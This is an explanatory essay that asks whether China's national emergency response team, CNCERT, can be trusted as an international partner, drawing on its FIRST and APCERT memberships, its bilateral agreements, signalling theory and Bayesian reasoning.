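# Can CNCERT be trusted as an international partner? Its memberships, its accusations against the United States, and AI risk information sharing

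## What is CNCERT, and what would another country have to trust it to do?

CNCERT is China's national computer emergency response team. It collects reports of security incidents on Chinese networks, warns the organisations at risk and deals with its counterparts abroad. Its full name is the National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China, and it often calls itself CNCERT/CC. It belongs to FIRST and APCERT, the worldwide and Asia-Pacific associations of such teams, and has cooperation agreements with dozens of foreign organisations. It has also published reports accusing US intelligence agencies of hacking Chinese targets, so other countries have a mixed record to judge it by. They have a new reason to do so because the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, and CNCERT could conceivably receive the warnings.

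### A phishing server in one country, victims in another

Carnegie Mellon University set up the first computer emergency response team (CERT) in 1988, after a self-copying program called the Morris worm paralysed a good part of the early internet. The university holds "CERT" as a trademark, so many teams use an equivalent term, computer security incident response team (CSIRT). There is no universally agreed definition of a national CSIRT. Dominioni and Hinkel write in *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation*, a 2025 policy brief from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, that the term is commonly understood to mean a team that the national authorities have formally designated as the central point for coordinating incident response. Such a team also issues early warnings and serves as the official contact for foreign teams.

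In an ordinary case, a criminal rents a server from a hosting company in China and puts a copy of a Malaysian bank's login page on it. Customers in Malaysia receive a text message with a link to the page, type in their passwords and lose money. The bank can see the fake page but has no power over the server. Malaysian police have no authority in China, and a formal request for legal assistance is slow, while a phishing page can do its damage in a day or two.

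The quick route is for one national team to contact the other. CyberSecurity Malaysia, which runs Malaysia's CERT, says in APCERT's annual report (2024) that it asks "trusted parties" in the country where a case originates to help resolve it. Its CERT responded to 5,917 incidents in 2023, and people reported fraud most often.

CNCERT/CC's English-language profile, *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China*, describes four steps that the request should go through on the Chinese side. CNCERT receives the report by email, fax, website or hotline, at any hour. It then decides whether to accept the report, and its list of accepted incidents includes phishing. Once it has enough evidence that the incident is real, it turns to the internet providers, domain registrars and security companies that can cut the page off. Finally, it tells the sender what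 came of the report, or why it declined the case. Its stated priorities include incidents reported by other national CERTs. This is the procedure on paper, and it gives little indication of how fast or how often it works.

The Malaysian team can check for itself whether the page is gone, but it has to trust CNCERT about the rest. The hosting company in China holds the server's logs, which may show how many people typed in a password, and the customer record, which may show who paid for the server. If CNCERT replies that the logs were empty, nobody in Malaysia can check. In its report, the Malaysian team also told CNCERT which bank was the target, when the bank's staff noticed, and perhaps which computers belonged to the victims.

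### From a ministry office to the internet regulator

CNCERT dates its founding to August 2001, while other accounts put the formal start in September 2002. They differ only on which step counts as the beginning. A government centre for network security had existed since 1999, and CNCERT grew out of a coordination centre for network emergencies that the Ministry of Information Industry set up in October 2000. In July 2003 the Communist Party's Organization Department approved CNCERT's present Chinese name and added cross-border incidents to its duties.

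In 2008 CNCERT passed to the new Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), and in March 2018 a reorganisation of party and state bodies moved it to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). A foreign team that writes to CNCERT is therefore writing to a subordinate of the CAC, which the US-China Business Council's *Cyberspace Administration of China/ Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission* (2021) describes as China's "central Internet regulator and censor". The CAC also acts as the office of a party commission that Xi Jinping chairs.

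CNCERT has nonetheless called itself "non-governmental" in its English-language profile, which gives partnership figures from 2021. In its 2023 entry in the APCERT report, it calls itself only a "non-profit cybersecurity technical center". The older label was misleading even before the CAC took over, because CNCERT's work made it part of the state, whatever its legal form. Under MIIT's 2009 rules on reporting internet security information (*互联网网络安全信息通报实施办法*), telecom operators, domain registries and others had to report such information, and the ministry entrusted CNCERT with collecting, analysing and publishing it.

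As those rules suggest, CNCERT's daily work is more coordination than repair. It owns few of the machines it protects. It has a presence in all 31 provinces, autonomous regions and municipalities of mainland China, and works through the operators, registrars and security companies there. It also runs the China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD), a catalogue of software and hardware flaws that an attacker could exploit. *CNCERT network security incident disposal cooperation* (2022), published by China Daily under CNCERT's name, describes it as the "leading unit" of the national emergency response system and states that it "coordinates and handles" more than 100,000 incidents a year. That is a large caseload if the phrase means the same thing there as it would to a foreign team.

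### Five bodies that are not CNCERT

On 1 August 2025 a Chinese organisation alleged that US hackers had used flaws in Microsoft's email servers to control the machines of a Chinese defence company for nearly a year. Press accounts disagree about which organisation it was. Bloomberg's *China Says US Exploited Old Microsoft Flaw for Cyberattacks* (2025) named the Cyber Security Association of China, as did the reporter whose question opens the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on cases of cyberattacks* (2025). The security newsletter Risky Business credited the CAC "together with its CERT team". Chinascope, a site that follows Chinese media, named CNCERT and cited the Association for part of the story. CNCERT may have been involved, but the press accounts do not establish that, and anyone judging the agency by its accusations first needs to know which ones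 it made.

The Association is a different kind of body from an emergency response team. It started in March 2016 with 257 founding members, including major internet firms, security companies and research institutions, according to Shine's *China's first national NPO in cyber security founded*. The Cyber Policy Portal, the UN institute's database of national cyber policies, classes it as a government-controlled industry association in its entry *Cyber Security Association of China (CSAC)*. Bloomberg calls it little known and notes that the CAC backs it. The CAC also backs CNCERT, which explains much of the confusion between the two.

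The National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) is even easier to confuse with CNCERT by name. In September 2022, CVERC accused the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, of tens of thousands of attacks on Chinese networks and of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does aerospace and defence research. SecurityWeek reports that other Chinese organisations also blamed the NSA for the university intrusion.

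China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security (MSS), has no published role in CNCERT. Analysts at the security company Recorded Future concluded that the MSS had probably delayed the publication of serious flaws in CNNVD, a vulnerability database. CNNVD is easily confused with CNCERT's own database, the CNVD, which that finding does not cover.

The police are also a separate body. The Ministry of Public Security handles domestic law enforcement and counterintelligence, according to researchers at NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, writing about a case in which two officers of a local police agency faced charges over cyberespionage abroad. The ministry also has its own powers over network security, and it runs a compliance scheme that ranks networks by sensitivity and requires stronger protection for the more sensitive ones. DigiChina's *Translation* (2020)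 describes a long-standing tension between that scheme and the newer framework that developed around China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017.

Finally, MIIT is CNCERT's former parent. It still regulates the telecommunications industry, and the 2018 reorganisation left it with a duty to support the technical infrastructure of the centre that moved to the CAC. It also has its own emergency response team for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. UNIDO's *China Industrial Control Systems Cyber Emergency Response Team (CIC)* describes this team as a public institution under the ministry. A press reference to "China's CERT" could in principle mean either CNCERT or the industrial team.

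These distinctions help identify who wrote a report, but they are much less useful for identifying who reads an incoming one, because separate offices can pass files to each other.

### Trusted to do what?

"Can we trust CNCERT?" is too broad to answer as a single question. In the phishing case it involves four separate questions, and an agency could do well on one and badly on another.

Another country would have to trust CNCERT to be competent. The Malaysian team needs it to find the right machine, reach the right company late on a Saturday, and get the page taken down before the next wave of text messages goes out. Outsiders can observe most of this. They can measure the time between report and removal, and after fifty cases they will have a decent estimate of how quickly CNCERT gets pages removed.

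Another country would have to trust CNCERT to report truthfully. CNCERT might find that the same server had also attacked two Malaysian ministries, and leave that out of its reply. Such an omission would be about as damaging as a false answer. The partner can sometimes catch either by comparing the reply with its own records, or with those of a third country hit by the same attacker, but this check is incomplete and depends on luck.

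Another country would have to trust CNCERT to keep the information it receives confidential. This matters little for a phishing address, which the criminal has already sent to thousands of people. It matters much more if the message describes a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, or lists machines that an intruder has already entered. If somebody at CNCERT passed such a message to an intelligence service, the sender might never find out.

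Finally, another country would have to trust CNCERT to act on a request even when the Chinese government would rather it did not. Suppose Malaysia sent the same request, but the server belonged to a contractor for a Chinese security agency instead of a criminal. CNCERT could cut the server off, admit that it cannot help, or reply that it found nothing. Ordinary crime never tests this, because the Chinese government has no reason to protect a man who steals bank passwords from Malaysians. Even a perfect record on 100,000 incidents a year would therefore be good evidence that CNCERT is competent, but almost no evidence that it is independent.

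None of these worries is unique to China. Australia's national team sits inside the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency. Dominioni and Hinkel drew on interviews and surveys with the national teams of twelve countries, including Russia and Japan but not China or the United States. They call lack of trust a systemic problem that is worse across borders than within them. They attribute it partly to politicisation, where a state declines to cooperate with others whose foreign policy differs from its own, and partly to teams being too close to the national security apparatus. They also describe teams that share only in exchange for something, or that answer a call for help only once the incident has begun to spread among their own users. Staff turnover also weakens trust, since much of it is between particular people who have met.

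### When a signal is informative

A foreign government cannot look inside CNCERT. It sees signals, meaning observable facts from which it infers qualities that it cannot observe: a membership, a signed agreement, a prompt reply. How far a signal should change its mind depends on how much more often trustworthy agencies show that signal than untrustworthy ones do. The ratio of the two frequencies is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic:

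posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A government that starts 30% confident that an agency is trustworthy has prior odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. The figures that follow are illustrative, not estimates about CNCERT.

A government that is 30% confident an agency is trustworthy starts with odds of 0.43. If the agency shows a signal that 95% of trustworthy agencies and 90% of untrustworthy ones show, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. The odds rise to 0.45, a probability of about 31%, so the government has learned almost nothing. If the signal is instead one that only 60% of trustworthy agencies and 10% of untrustworthy ones show, the ratio is 6, the odds rise to 2.57, and confidence rises to about 72%. The second signal is far better evidence, even though fewer trustworthy agencies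 show it, because untrustworthy agencies so seldom do.

The same figures also give the effect of a missing signal, for which the ratio compares the agencies that do not show it.

| Signal (illustrative) | Likelihood ratio if present | Confidence if present | Confidence if absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of trustworthy agencies show it, 90% of untrustworthy ones | 1.06 | 31% | 18% |
| 60% of trustworthy agencies show it, 10% of untrustworthy ones | 6 | 72% | 16% |

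The signal in the first row is weak evidence when present because nearly everyone shows it, but its absence would be a real warning, lowering confidence from 30% to 18%. Some credentials work this way, and a national team without one would need to explain why.

The likelihood ratios of several weak signals can be multiplied together only if the signals are independent. Ten independent signals with a ratio of 1.06 would raise 30% to about 42%, but if the second partner signed because the first had, the second signature adds little evidence. CNCERT counted partnerships with 289 teams in 83 countries and regions in 2023, and these should not be treated as 289 independent signals. Each ratio also has to refer to a single kind of trustworthiness. A fast takedown may have a high likelihood ratio for competence and a ratio of almost exactly 1 for discretion, because an agency that leaks can take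 down a phishing page just as quickly as one that does not.

The confidence a government needs depends on what it wants to send. If sharing brings a gain G when the agency is trustworthy and a loss L when it is not, sharing is worthwhile once the probability of trustworthiness exceeds L / (L + G). For a phishing address, the gain might be ten times the loss (these numbers are also illustrative). That puts the threshold at 9%, so even the sceptic at 30% should send the report. If the loss is four times the gain, as it might be for an unrepaired flaw, the threshold rises to 80%, and a government that the stronger signal had brought to 72% should still hold back. Countries that distrust each other can therefore sensibly exchange phishing reports for years without ever exchanging anything more sensitive.

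### Costly signals and cheap ones

Why would untrustworthy agencies fail to show a signal, if showing it makes others trust them? Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gives the classic answer. In his model, some workers produce 1 unit and others 2, but employers cannot see which applicants are more productive. Education teaches nobody anything useful, and an amount *y* of it costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to everyone who has at least some level *y\** and 1 to everyone else. If *y\** is between 1 and 2, reaching it costs the less productive workers more than the raise of 1 and the more productive workers less, so only the more productive workers do it and employers can tell the two groups apart.

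An action helps distinguish a discreet agency from an indiscreet one only if it burdens the indiscreet one more. Expense alone doesn't show this, although people in diplomacy take a large outlay as a mark of sincerity. Running a hotline day and night costs both kinds of agency the same amount, and the indiscreet one may have the stronger motive to pay if it hopes to collect what foreigners report. A hotline is therefore decent evidence that an agency can handle cases, but poor evidence about where the reports go afterwards.

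Any agency can profess a commitment to cooperation, whether or not it means it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that messages can carry information even when false ones would be just as easy to send, provided the sender and receiver want sufficiently similar things, and that they carry less as interests diverge. CNCERT and its Malaysian counterpart both want the bank thief's server gone, so the Malaysians have good reason to believe a one-line email saying that it is gone, and they can check it in any case. Their interests diverge when CNCERT emails to say that no Chinese state agency had anything to do with an intrusion, because a dishonest agency that had found evidence of involvement would send the same email as an honest one that had found none.

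Strong evidence of CNCERT's independence would have to be an action that is much harder for an agency under orders than for one with some freedom. Giving a foreign team the logs of a server that a Chinese state contractor had used would count. A prompt and accurate reply to a request that embarrassed a Chinese ministry would also count, though less strongly.

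## What does membership in FIRST and APCERT show?

CNCERT joined FIRST in 2002 and helped found APCERT in 2003, so these memberships are among its oldest international credentials. They are evidence that CNCERT is trustworthy only to the extent that the two associations reject or expel untrustworthy teams.

### Two sponsors, a questionnaire and a visit

*Membership Process for Teams* (FIRST, 2023) lists fifteen steps to full membership, which FIRST expects to take about seven months. A candidate must first find two full members to sponsor it, and the main sponsor should come from outside the candidate's parent organisation. The candidate then scores itself on a standard questionnaire, the Security Incident Management Maturity Model (SIM3). The main sponsor reviews the scores and spends about a day visiting the team, in person or by video. Both sponsors write letters of support, and FIRST's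 model letter includes a statement that they have worked with the candidate.

The application then goes to FIRST. The secretariat checks the paperwork, a membership committee reviews it, and the existing members have about two weeks to object. If the candidate and its sponsors cannot resolve an objection, the application fails. Otherwise the board votes on it.

SIM3 has 44 items, each scored from 0 to 4, and FIRST sets a minimum score for only eleven of them. A score of 2 means the team has written something down. A score of 3 means the head of the team, or someone above, has formally approved it. A score of 4 means someone above the head of the team also audits it, and FIRST does not require a 4 for any item.

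| What FIRST requires | Minimum score |
|---|---|
| Mandate, constituency (whom the team serves), authority, responsibility, description of services, and a document that ties these together | 3 |
| A process for taking serious matters to senior management | 3 |
| A code of conduct, cover for absent staff (at least three members), and contact with other teams | 2 |
| A process for handling confidential information | 2 |

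The handling of confidential information matters most to a foreign partner, but it has the lower of the two minimum scores, which a team can meet with just a written procedure. The other 33 items, including how fast a team answers its peers and how it resolves incidents, have no minimum. So even as evidence of competence, the questionnaire mostly shows that a team has the required documents. The sponsors' experience of working with the candidate is probably better evidence.

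The site visit goes further. *FIRST Site Visit Requirements and Assessment* (Ruefle, Rajnovic and colleagues, 2020) gives its main purpose as protecting the confidentiality of what members share. Under this guide, which predates the current process, the sponsor checks where the team stores its files, who can open its incident records, how it destroys old disks and whether it has a soundproof room for sensitive conversations. The sponsor also asks for a policy on what staff of the parent organisation may see. That is the right question to ask about CNCERT, whose parent is the CAC, but the guide requires only that such a policy exist and does not specify how much the parent may see.

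Ruefle and colleagues write that the sponsor visits to establish facts, "not to investigate or judge", and that a successful visit does not make a team trusted. If a team has several offices, the sponsor needs to see only one, which need not be the main one, so a visit may miss much of an agency as spread out as CNCERT.

An undated and probably old flyer from FIRST lists an annual fee of $2,000 and an application fee of $800, which FIRST waived for some teams. A national government could easily pay these fees whether or not its agency was discreet, so paying them is not evidence of discretion.

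CNCERT joined FIRST nearly two decades before FIRST began using SIM3 to judge applicants in November 2021, so it did not go through the process in this form. In its process document, FIRST asks teams to review their own details once a year but schedules no second site visit. CNCERT's admission is therefore mainly evidence of what its sponsors thought of it in 2002, when it answered to a different ministry.

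### What nobody checks

FIRST does not require its members to be independent of the state. Its application form lists "government" and "national" among the types of team, and its members include military teams. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, for example, announced its team's admission in *The Ministry of Defence’s Cyber Incident Response Center is now a member* while the country was at war. FIRST would have few national teams if it excluded those that answer to a government.

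FIRST's membership questionnaire also has no item on whether a team's public statements are honest or accurate, and sponsors don't have to compare a candidate's past reports with the evidence for them. The closest requirement is a code of conduct, but that covers how staff behave, and FIRST only recommends its own code of ethics. A team could publish a baseless accusation against another member's government and still meet all eleven requirements.

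The form does include an optional question about whether the law affects how a team handles information. A candidate whose domestic law required it to give foreign reports to another agency could skip the question and still complete the application.

FIRST states on its organisation page that it "exercises no authority over the organization and operation of individual member teams", so it cannot vouch for how CNCERT runs its office. The rule is sensible for a voluntary association, since few governments would let their teams join without it.

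### The Traffic Light Protocol

Many teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that FIRST maintains. The sender picks a label to tell recipients how widely they may share the message.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
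| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Suppose the Malaysian team discovers that an intruder has broken into forty machines at Chinese companies, and sends CNCERT the list marked TLP:AMBER. CNCERT may pass the entries on to the companies, as the Malaysian team intends, because under the standard a national team's clients include the organisations it serves. It is much less clear whether the CAC is part of CNCERT's organisation, one of its clients or an outsider. A CNCERT official could share the list with the CAC and sincerely believe that the label allowed it.

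The Malaysians could choose a stricter label, TLP:RED or TLP:AMBER+STRICT, but then CNCERT could not warn the companies. A national team is useful because it can reach so many organisations, but that reach also makes it hard to limit how far the information it receives will spread.

The labels have no legal force. FIRST strongly recommends that members respect them but does not require it, though it does expect applicants to describe how they use the protocol. An older version of FIRST's Operational Framework, archived in 2009, was stricter about information in general. Members had to obey any limits the originator set, which only the originator could relax, and could not pass on information that came without instructions.

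Under those older rules, the steering committee could, by a two-thirds vote, suspend or expel a member for breaking the framework, not cooperating, contributing nothing or not paying its fee. The member had a right to reply before expulsion. A team could have lost its membership over a proven leak, but only if somebody had noticed the leak, traced it to one recipient among several and persuaded two-thirds of the committee. In practice, a sender relies almost entirely on the recipient's wish to keep its good reputation.

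### Suspended for export rules and for a war

FIRST has suspended members, but the best-known cases had little to do with leaks. In September 2019 it suspended Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, acting on legal advice after the United States tightened its export rules in August, according to FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*. The Council on Foreign Relations (2019) treated the suspension as another effect of the US blacklisting Huawei.

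FIRST has an international membership, but it must follow American rules because it is a nonprofit corporation registered in North Carolina. Its leadership was clearly unhappy about the suspension, and Chris Gibson, then its executive director, said that everyone should work to "limit the impact of sanctions or export regulations on incident responders". TechNode (2019) said the suspension could put many Huawei users at risk because members share threat intelligence. It also listed Alibaba, another Chinese company, among FIRST's notable members, so FIRST did not suspend Huawei simply for being Chinese.

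In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members, including the industrial security team of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Kaspersky (2022) described the suspension as temporary and objected that it called into question "the fundamental principle of trust". The complaint has some force, because if a team can lose its place over its government's actions, its own good conduct does not protect it. The opposing view is that a Russian team, however decent its staff, could not promise to keep information from a government at war, so other members had reason to stop sharing information with it before anything went wrong.

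Neither suspension affected CNCERT, which remains a member. But FIRST suspended these teams because of US restrictions and the invasion of Ukraine, so CNCERT's continued membership is only weak evidence that it has kept confidences. It mainly shows that the United States has not applied to CNCERT the kind of restriction it applied to Huawei, and that China's government has done nothing that the board treated like the invasion. Likewise, a future suspension would not prove that CNCERT had done anything wrong, because the United States could cause one by applying such a restriction to CNCERT.

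### Neighbours, drills and Taiwan

APCERT is smaller than FIRST, and its members know each other better. CNCERT was one of the fifteen teams, from twelve economies, that founded it in February 2003. Japan's national team runs the secretariat. The members elect a steering committee, and CNCERT has held seats on it. This is somewhat better evidence that CNCERT can be trusted than membership alone, because the voters include teams that have sent CNCERT reports and know whether it answered. But they may also vote for diplomatic reasons, since a regional body that left out the region's largest network would look odd.

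APCERT runs an annual drill in which participating teams have a few hours to analyse evidence from an invented incident, contact the right people and report back. Other teams can see who replied and how well, so the drill is one of the few occasions when outsiders can observe a national team's work directly instead of reading its own account.

The drill tests a narrow range of qualities. The victims are imaginary, so nobody is tempted to exploit what they learn about them. The attacker is imaginary too, and the organisers have no reason to make it an agency of a member's own government. A team that would bury evidence against its own intelligence service can therefore do as well in the drill as one that would share it. The drill is good practice for the phishing case, and it keeps contact details up to date, which matters when a real incident starts at night.

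APCERT's annual report is a weaker source. Each team writes its own chapter, usually about its organisation, the incidents it handled and the events it attended. CNCERT's count of its foreign partnerships comes from one of these chapters. A reader can compare such figures across years and check them with the partners. But the teams count incidents differently, so a higher total for China than for Malaysia is little evidence of which team is better. The reports are most useful as a record of what CNCERT is willing to tell its peers about itself.

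Teams from Taiwan and mainland China both belong to APCERT. The association uses the term "economies" instead of countries, and it lists the Taiwanese teams under "Chinese Taipei", the name Taiwan uses at the Olympics. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and works hard to keep it out of bodies whose members are states. The teams' shared membership in APCERT shows that the Chinese government will let its technical staff work alongside people whose government it does not recognise, provided the wording does not imply that Taiwan is a country. Because Beijing has accepted this arrangement, it is not evidence that CNCERT can act against Beijing's wishes.

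### More than 820 members

At the start of 2026, FIRST had more than 820 member teams in over 110 countries, according to SecurityBrief's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). Members included the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Google, Airbus, Samsung, a South African bank and Colombia's national team. Because so many different organisations belong, membership does little to distinguish any one of them.

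Bayes' rule puts a ceiling on how much it can do. Write *T* for "the team is trustworthy" and *M* for "the team is a member". Then:

P(*T* | *M*) = P(*M* | *T*) × P(*T*) / P(*M*)

Since P(*M* | *T*) cannot be greater than 1, a government's confidence after learning of the membership cannot exceed P(*T*) / P(*M*), which is its starting confidence divided by the share of comparable teams that are members. This limit is lower when membership is more common.

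The right share for national teams is uncertain. Dividing the 110 countries with a member by the 193 member states of the United Nations gives a crude figure of 57%. At that share, learning that CNCERT is a member could raise a government's confidence in it from 30% to at most 53%, and only if every trustworthy team had joined. But 57% is too low for a comparison with CNCERT, because some of the countries without a member have no working national team. Among large countries with long-established teams, the share must be much higher. If it is 90%, the same news could raise confidence from 30% to at most 33%.

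The sceptic would learn more from a team's not being a member than from its membership. Suppose again that 90% of comparable teams are members, and 95% of the trustworthy ones. The sceptic's confidence in a team outside FIRST would then fall from 30% to 15%. That inference would be fair if the team had never applied or other members had refused it, but poor if it had lost its place as Huawei did.

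Membership is probably better evidence of competence than these figures suggest, since the sponsors and the questionnaire check for some of it. For discretion, the likelihood ratio must be close to 1, because an agency that wanted to collect foreign secrets would have at least as much reason to join as an honest one. FIRST offers members mailing lists, a contact directory, a chat service and a platform for exchanging technical traces of attacks.

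### A reputation to lose

The better argument for membership is that joining gives a team duties and regular contact with other members. A member has to name a representative, and FIRST's *Guidelines for the Membership Application Process*, an older document, made that person responsible for keeping sensitive information confidential within the team. Members also go to the same conferences year after year. An engineer from another team who has met someone from CNCERT there can call that person directly, and will remember whether the last call helped. Ruefle and colleagues expect trust between teams to develop this way, "with time and through interaction".

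Repeated contact also gives a team a reputation to lose. Suppose CNCERT could gain *B* by passing a confidential message to another agency, its good standing is worth *V* to it, and a leak would be discovered with probability *q*. If discovery would destroy that standing, CNCERT benefits from leaking only when *B* is greater than *qV*. If *V* is 100, to take an illustrative figure, and half of all leaks are discovered, the risk to its reputation deters CNCERT from leaking any message from which it would gain less than 50. If only one leak in fifty is discovered, that threshold falls to 2.

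This works well for answering requests. The Malaysian team notices at once if CNCERT ignores it, so *q* is close to 1, and even a modest concern for reputation should keep CNCERT replying. But it works badly for keeping secrets, because an intelligence service that receives a useful file has a strong reason to hide where it came from.

A sender can raise *q* a little by including a decoy in its message, such as the address of an otherwise unused server that it has mentioned only to CNCERT. If a stranger later probes that server with suspicious precision, the sender has reason to think that the message was passed on. The test catches careless recipients more often than careful ones, and it can't identify who passed the message on. Still, a few years of such tests would reveal more about CNCERT's discretion than its two decades in FIRST have.

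The argument also assumes that whoever decides to leak would bear the consequences. CNCERT's engineers would suffer if foreign colleagues stopped answering their calls. A higher official who ordered them to hand over a file might not care, or might never learn of the damage. Membership gives the staff a reason to resist such an order or argue against it, but not the power to refuse. Written agreements between CNCERT and individual foreign teams could in principle add firmer obligations.

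## What do CNCERT's bilateral agreements commit it to?

By November 2022 CNCERT had signed memoranda of cooperation with 33 foreign organisations. It does not appear to have published any of them, so outsiders have to infer what it promised from similar agreements, its own accounts of cases and what its partners say. On that evidence, the memoranda probably bind CNCERT to very little, although it seems to cooperate readily against ordinary crime.

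### 275 partners, 33 signatures

Only a small share of CNCERT's partners have signed a memorandum. In an account of joint cases that China Daily carried in 2022, CNCERT counted partnerships with 274 organisations in 81 countries and regions. By November of that year, China Daily put the figures at 275 and 82, so about one partner in eight had signed. For 2023, CNCERT counted 289 teams in 83 countries and regions but gave no figure for memoranda, and no newer count of partners or memoranda seems to be available.

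CNCERT counts 289 partners in 83 places, or about three and a half per place. Few countries have more than one or two national teams, so most of the partners must be something else, such as company or university teams. CNCERT does not explain in any of these counts what an organisation must do to become a partner, and exchanging contact details may be enough.

Low turnout at CNCERT's online partnership conference in December 2020 suggests that many of its partnerships involve little active cooperation. *Event Wrap* (2021), a note from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reports that about 100 people took part. Even if each came from a different partner, they would have represented little more than a third of the 274 partners CNCERT counted in 2021. But a single online event during a pandemic is a rough measure, and a team that skips a conference may still answer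 emails from CNCERT.

Signing an agreement is a harder step than joining a list, because somebody with authority on each side has to approve a document. CW Pakistan's *Pakistan and China Strengthen Cybersecurity Cooperation Through New MoU* (2025) reported that Pakistan's federal cabinet approved a memorandum between the country's national team and CNCERT in March 2025. But such an agreement is mostly evidence of good relations between two governments. Pakistan's ministers had many reasons to sign an agreement with China that had nothing to do with how well CNCERT keeps secrets.

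### What a memorandum usually covers

Memoranda between response teams tend to be short and practical. Each side names a contact and agrees to help take down harmful servers, protect confidential material, and share indicators, which are technical traces of an attack, such as an internet address or a file fingerprint, that others can check for. The text normally states that it is not legally binding and that both sides will act within their own laws. If CNCERT's memoranda follow this pattern, a partner could detect some breaches far more easily than others.

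| Usual clause | What it would ask of CNCERT | Could the partner detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Contact points | Keep a named person or desk reachable | Yes, at the first unanswered call |
| Takedown requests | Try to get harmful servers and pages cut off | Usually, by checking whether they still respond |
| Exchange of indicators | Pass on traces of attacks that concern the partner | Only in part, since it cannot see what CNCERT left out |
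| Confidentiality | Limit who sees what the partner sends | Rarely |

Officials describe comparable agreements in equally general terms. Malaysia's national team and Azerbaijan's Electronic Security Service signed one in October 2025 that covers joint training, preventing incidents and sharing good practice, according to AzVision.az's *Azerbaijan, Malaysia ink MoU on cybersecurity cooperation* (2025). The US cybersecurity agency CISA signed one in 2023 with South Korea's National Intelligence Service, which runs one of that country's two national teams. They agreed to consult regularly on threat responses and improve communication between their response teams, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, Korea sign MoU to exchange cyber threat information, cybersecurity best practices*. An agreement between CNCERT and a country that distrusts it could use almost the same words, but the United States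 and South Korea probably share much more under theirs because they are military allies.

If CNCERT broke a memorandum of this kind, its partner could complain or stop cooperating, but the partner could do both without a memorandum. The document may matter more inside CNCERT, where an engineer who wants to send a list of infected Chinese machines to a foreign team can point to an agreement that superiors have already approved. In an agency under the CAC, that permission could well be more useful than the promise to the partner, though superiors would still be free to withdraw it.

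### China, Japan and South Korea

Neither Japan nor South Korea seems to have published the terms of an agreement with CNCERT, though both have old, active response teams that deal with a lot of traffic from China. Japan's team, JPCERT/CC, wrote in its 2023 chapter of APCERT's annual report that it exchanges memoranda with "various security organisations". South Korea's KrCERT/CC wrote that it exchanges them with response teams among APCERT's members. Neither named CNCERT, and none of the three teams mentioned a three-way agreement among its international partnerships. If they have one, its date and terms are not public.

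The three governments do have a documented arrangement at a higher level, a cyber policy consultation they have held in rotation since 2014, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Cyber Policy Consultation Among Korea, China, and Japan*. Senior diplomats from the three foreign ministries led the third round in Tokyo in February 2017, joined by officials from other ministries and agencies. They compared recent developments and national strategies, according to *3rd Trilateral Cyber Policy Consultation held in Tokyo, Japan* (2017), a notice from TCS, the secretariat the three countries share. The foreign ministries met again online in December 2020, and the agenda in TCS's *Director-Generals' Meetings* included the effect of COVID-19 on cybersecurity. These policy talks may make it easier for the response teams to work together, but they don't oblige CNCERT to answer a request from Tokyo.

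CNCERT has also taken part in a less formal dialogue among researchers and companies from the three countries, which included discussion of incident response. KGRI, a research institute at Keio University in Tokyo, records that people from the CAC and the Chinese foreign ministry also attended. A Japanese engineer could have met a CNCERT counterpart there, but the counterpart's superiors might have been able to hear their conversation.

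### A control server, from first email to closed case

In 2023 a government agency in Kazakhstan asked the national team, KZ-CERT, to examine a laptop. The team found ransomware, a Trojan and botnet software, which lets a criminal control many infected machines from one server. In its chapter of APCERT's report, KZ-CERT listed fingerprints for 19 malicious files but did not say where the control server was. If the server had been in Shanghai, KZ-CERT would have had a good reason to write to CNCERT.

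KZ-CERT would also have had a memorandum to rely on. It belongs to a state company, STS JSC, whose *International cooperation in the field of information security* includes CNCERT among the 22 entries in its list of active memoranda. The agreement would help most at the start, because KZ-CERT would know whom to contact and could encrypt its message with a key the two teams had already exchanged. It would send the server's address, the fingerprints and the exact times the laptop had connected, and ask CNCERT to have the server cut off and its logs preserved.

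Once CNCERT had accepted the report and confirmed that the server was controlling infected machines, it would contact the hosting company. The company might find that its customer was also a victim. Attackers often take over computers in other countries to hide where they are, as CISSM (2019), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, points out. Cutting off the server could shut down an innocent business, so the company might prefer to remove the malware and leave the rest running. CNCERT would then report the result to KZ-CERT, and both teams would close the case. KZ-CERT could check for itself that the server had stopped sending commands, but not whether anyone had kept the logs.

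CNCERT's published procedure does not require a memorandum at any stage. CNCERT/CC gives priority to reports from other national teams whether or not they have signed anything, so on paper a team with no agreement would get the same treatment as Kazakhstan's.

### Ten thousand incidents in six months

CNCERT says that it and its partners handled more than 10,000 cross-border incidents in the first half of 2022, including phishing, malicious scanning, malware and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. At that pace, the year's total would be about 20,000, a fifth of the 100,000 incidents that CNCERT says it handles annually. CNCERT does not define an incident, so a list of 500 infected machines sent to a foreign team could count as one incident or as 500. "Handled" could mean that somebody fixed the machines or only that CNCERT forwarded the list.

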